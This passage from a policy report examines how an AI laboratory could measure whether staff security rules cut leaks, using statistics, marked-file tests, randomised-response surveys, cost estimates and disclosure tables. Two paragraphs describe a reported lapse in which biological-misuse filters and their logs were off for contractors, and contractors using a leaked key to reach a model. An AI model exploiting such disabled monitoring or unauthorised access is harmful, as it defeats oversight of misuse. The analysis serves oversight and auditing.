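If the rate of leaks did not change, each of the nine leaks was as likely to happen in the second year as in the first. The chance that three or fewer of them would happen in the second year is then 130 in 512, or about one in four. Even a fall from six leaks to one would happen by chance about one time in 16. At a much larger employer, a fall from 60 discovered leaks to 30 would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand.

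A year with no leaks is weak evidence that the leak rate is low. A laboratory that averages three leaks a year has a 5% chance of a year with none, so at 95% confidence, one year without leaks is compatible with a true rate of up to three a year. Three such years in a row would lower that limit to one a year.

These calculations assume that leaks happen independently, at a steady average rate, and that the laboratory is equally good at discovering them in both years. If one unhappy employee gives a reporter four stories, the leaks aren't independent. Totals then vary more from year to year, so a fall from six to three is even easier to explain by chance. Staff also have more to leak in a year with two launches than in a year with none, so the average rate may not be steady.

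Employers often introduce rules after an unusually bad year, so the next year would probably be better even if the rules had no effect. If the true average stays at 4.5 leaks a year, a year with six leaks has a 70% chance of being followed by one with fewer. INSA's own example, about an invented company, has this weakness. The company notices a rise in attempts to connect removable drives, clarifies its policy and retrains its staff. Attempts then fall by 25% over several quarters, and the manager credits the programme in a report to the board. Without a comparison group, the company can't know whether attempts would have fallen anyway.

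Displacement can produce the same numbers. The next table uses invented averages. In it, the laboratory discovers 30% of leaks from company laptops but only 5% of leaks through conversation, and the new rule moves 12 leaks from laptops to conversation without preventing any.

| Route | Leaks before | Discovered before | Leaks after | Discovered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company laptops | 18 | 5.4 | 6 | 1.8 |
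| Conversation | 12 | 0.6 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Total | 30 | 6 | 30 | 3 |

A laboratory can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a rule that works. If it cuts its leaks from 20 to 10 but discovers 60% of them instead of 30%, it will count six leaks both times. The number of leaks discovered, like Apple's yearly count of people caught, is therefore poor evidence of success. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that the company's recent actions "show that program doing its job", according to NDTV. But finding the recorder in the conference room doesn't show how many others, if any, OpenAI's staff have missed.

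### Better measures than a total

The laboratory should record the route of every leak and the kind of secret that got out, since three leaked designs may do more harm than six leaked launch dates. If laptop leaks fall while leaks by other routes rise, it should suspect that the rules have shifted some leaks to those routes. But leaks are so few that it might see only a fall from five laptop leaks to two, while leaks through conversation stay at one, which is too little evidence to tell whether any shift occurred.

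A laboratory should also assign each leak to the year it happened. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Metrics and Measures of Effectiveness* (2019) recommends tracking the average time between a harmful act and its discovery. TSMC took 23 months to tell prosecutors about the first photograph of its screens. If a laboratory is equally slow, its latest year will tend to look better than the one before, because some of that year's leaks haven't been discovered yet.

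Two people who had no part in writing the rule should separately judge whether it could have prevented each known leak, then compare answers. Whoever wrote the rule will probably overestimate how many leaks it could have stopped. A personal-device rule could have applied to at most three of the ten public leaks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the laboratory's leaks are similar, even a perfect rule would prevent only about 30% of them, so if leaks fell by 50%, something else must also have contributed.

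Authorised tests can provide more data than leaks do, because the laboratory decides how many attempts to make. It asks a few trusted employees to try to take harmless files out of the building or off the network. Each file carries a hidden mark to distinguish it from a real secret. If 30 of 40 attempts succeed before the rule and 15 of 40 succeed afterwards, the success rate has halved, just as the number of leaks did. But chance would produce a fall that large only about one time in a thousand, compared with one in four for the leaks.

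A small test can make a control look better than it is. If guards stop all ten attempts to carry a drive out, they could still be missing up to 26% of attempts, at 95% confidence. Testers know they won't lose their jobs, so they may be bolder than a real leaker. The tests also don't measure how many employees want to leak, and they don't cover leaks by word of mouth.

Test files should look like real ones. Greitzer and Ferryman tested a tool that searched the emails of 167 people for word choices associated with certain personality traits. They added writing by six known offenders, including the double agent Aldrich Ames, the eighteenth-century traitor Benedict Arnold and Adolf Hitler. The tool ranked all six highest for neuroticism. But as Greitzer and Ferryman point out, the added texts differed from the emails in format, era and the kind of person who wrote them. The result therefore doesn't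 prove that the tool can pick out a disloyal employee from the emails of a modern office.

Frequent tests can also show whether monitoring is switched on. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security parts of that report, describes an 11-month failure in Anthropic's filters against biological misuse. For contractors who rate the models' answers, a setting had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. If data-loss prevention failed in this way, the laboratory would record no blocked files and might take that as a sign that its rules were working. Testing the system with one marked file a week would reveal the problem within days.

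A developer can easily measure use of its approved messaging tool before and after a rule takes effect. If traffic rises from 1,000 messages a day to 1,400, staff may have moved work conversations there from their private phones, or they may be busier before a launch. They may also have moved only the routine messages and kept the sensitive ones on Signal.

An anonymous survey can ask about private phones directly, but people who fear being identified may lie. Randomised response gives them some protection. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails, so no individual "yes" proves that someone uses private apps for work. Suppose all 440 people in the laboratory's middle tier take part and 264 answer "yes". The coin accounts for about 220 of those answers. The other 44 come from the roughly 220 people who had to tell the truth,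 which suggests that 20% of the tier use private apps for work. The coin tosses also make the estimate less accurate. The true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%, so a second survey would detect only a large change.

### Introducing a rule team by team

The laboratory could compare teams that have the rule with teams still waiting for it. For example, 12 teams could adopt the rule in random order, three each quarter. A launch or a burst of press interest that causes more leaks in one quarter should affect both groups. The random order stops managers from putting the most enthusiastic teams first, which would make the rule look easier to follow than it is.

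This works badly for leaks themselves. If the 12 teams have six known leaks a year between them, they can expect 4.5 in the first three quarters, while some teams are still waiting for the rule. Over that period the teams spend, in total, as much time under the rule as without it, so a useless rule would leave about 2.25 leaks in each condition. A rule that halved leaks would leave about 2.25 without the rule and 1.1 with it. Nobody could reliably distinguish those results. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a halving by the usual statistical standards, the laboratory would need 50 to 70 leaks in total, which would take more than a decade.

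Several teams may know the same secret, so the laboratory often can't tell which team leaked it. If a team with the rule starts using the approved tool, the people they talk to in other teams will use the tool more too, which makes the rule's effect look smaller.

A staggered introduction is much more useful for measuring things that happen often, such as successful file tests, messages on the approved tool and minutes lost, because the laboratory would have hundreds of observations within a few months. People who can reach model weights should get the strict rules at once and stay out of the comparison, because the knowledge gained by making them wait wouldn't justify the risk.

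### What a rule costs

If a rule takes ten minutes a day from 500 people over 230 working days, it uses about 19,000 hours a year, the equivalent of 10 to 11 full-time staff. At $200 an hour, that is about $3.8 million. If the rule prevents three leaks a year, each costs about $1.3 million to prevent. A board might pay that to keep a design secret, but not a launch date. If the fall from six leaks to three was only chance, the laboratory has spent $3.8 million without preventing any.

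The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the rule takes ten minutes. Staff who dislike the rule may say it takes 20, which would double the estimate. Timing people at the lockers gives a more reliable figure but leaves out interrupted work and conversations that never take place. The laboratory should both ask staff and time them, then report the range.

Requests for exceptions can show where a rule gets in the way of work, but changes in their number are ambiguous. Requests may rise because the rule causes more trouble, or because more people are obeying it and asking first. They may fall because the rule causes less trouble, or because staff have given up asking and use their phones anyway. Comparing requests with the survey on private apps would help, because a fall in requests is worrying if private messaging rises at the same time.

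Resignations matter more but are harder to interpret. If an average of 50 of the 500 people leave each year, then in about one year in six, 57 or more will leave by chance alone. People also rarely leave for a single reason, and they may be too polite to blame the security team in an exit interview.

Close monitoring can make staff resentful, so the laboratory should also count its false alarms. The Software Engineering Institute warns that false alarms can alienate employees, drive good ones away and even make insider threats worse. INSA adds that an employer should look for side effects such as interference with legitimate whistleblowing. The laboratory could ask in its survey whether staff know how to report a danger lawfully and whether they would feel safe doing so. It should not count reports to outside authorities, because it must not monitor them.

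### What a developer should report

No AI developer appears to publish figures showing whether its rules on staff phones, messages or posts reduce leaks. Anthropic's Risk Reports, two long assessments of the dangers from its models, come closest. The first, from February 2026, included a section on the security of model weights. In the second, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic listed ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, and acknowledged that it does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders. It also redacted its caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six, so an outsider can't tell which controls work as described.

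The August report does give times for one incident. In April, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use Mythos for about two weeks. This may be the same case as the private forum's use of the model. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Developers should publish both figures, because the containment time measures only their response, while the length of access gives a better idea of how well they notice unauthorised use.

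*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers tell regulators how many people have each level of access, any violations of security rules, how many people have been flagged as possible risks, and the results of break-in tests that imitate an insider. Developers should also present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain anything they leave out. The information about insiders would go into a confidential annex because it could help a thief.

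Those figures would show how often staff break rules, but not displacement or cost. The next table adds measures of both and suggests what a developer could safely publish.

| Subject | For the board and regulators | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | People under each rule, by level of access | Rounded totals |
| Known leaks | Route, kind of secret, dates of leak and discovery, whether the rule could have prevented it | Yearly totals by route |
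| File tests | Attempts and successes for each route | Number of attempts and overall success rate |
| Private messaging | Survey results by level of access, with response rates | Overall estimate and its margin of error |
| Cost | Hours lost, exceptions requested and refused, resignations | Hours lost and number of exceptions |
| Enforcement | People flagged, cleared and punished, by seniority | Totals |
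| Limits | Changes in detection, missing data, other explanations for the results | The same, with necessary redactions |

The developer should leave out survey results for very small groups, because colleagues could guess who gave which answer. It should also keep the same definitions each year. If it stops counting accidental leaks, for example, its leak count will fall even if staff behaviour has not changed.

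An outside auditor should be able to repeat some of the file tests and read the original records of a random sample of incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent assessment of AI companies, calls for deep access to information and discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay for the audit. Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, even though the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

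Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board, can demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports. The trust had not asked for one when the August report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Before introducing a rule, the laboratory's board should write down what result would make it change or drop the rule, because otherwise the head of security can call almost any result a success. For example, the board could decide to reconsider the phone rule if file tests succeed as often after a year as before, or if the rule takes up more than 15 minutes a day.
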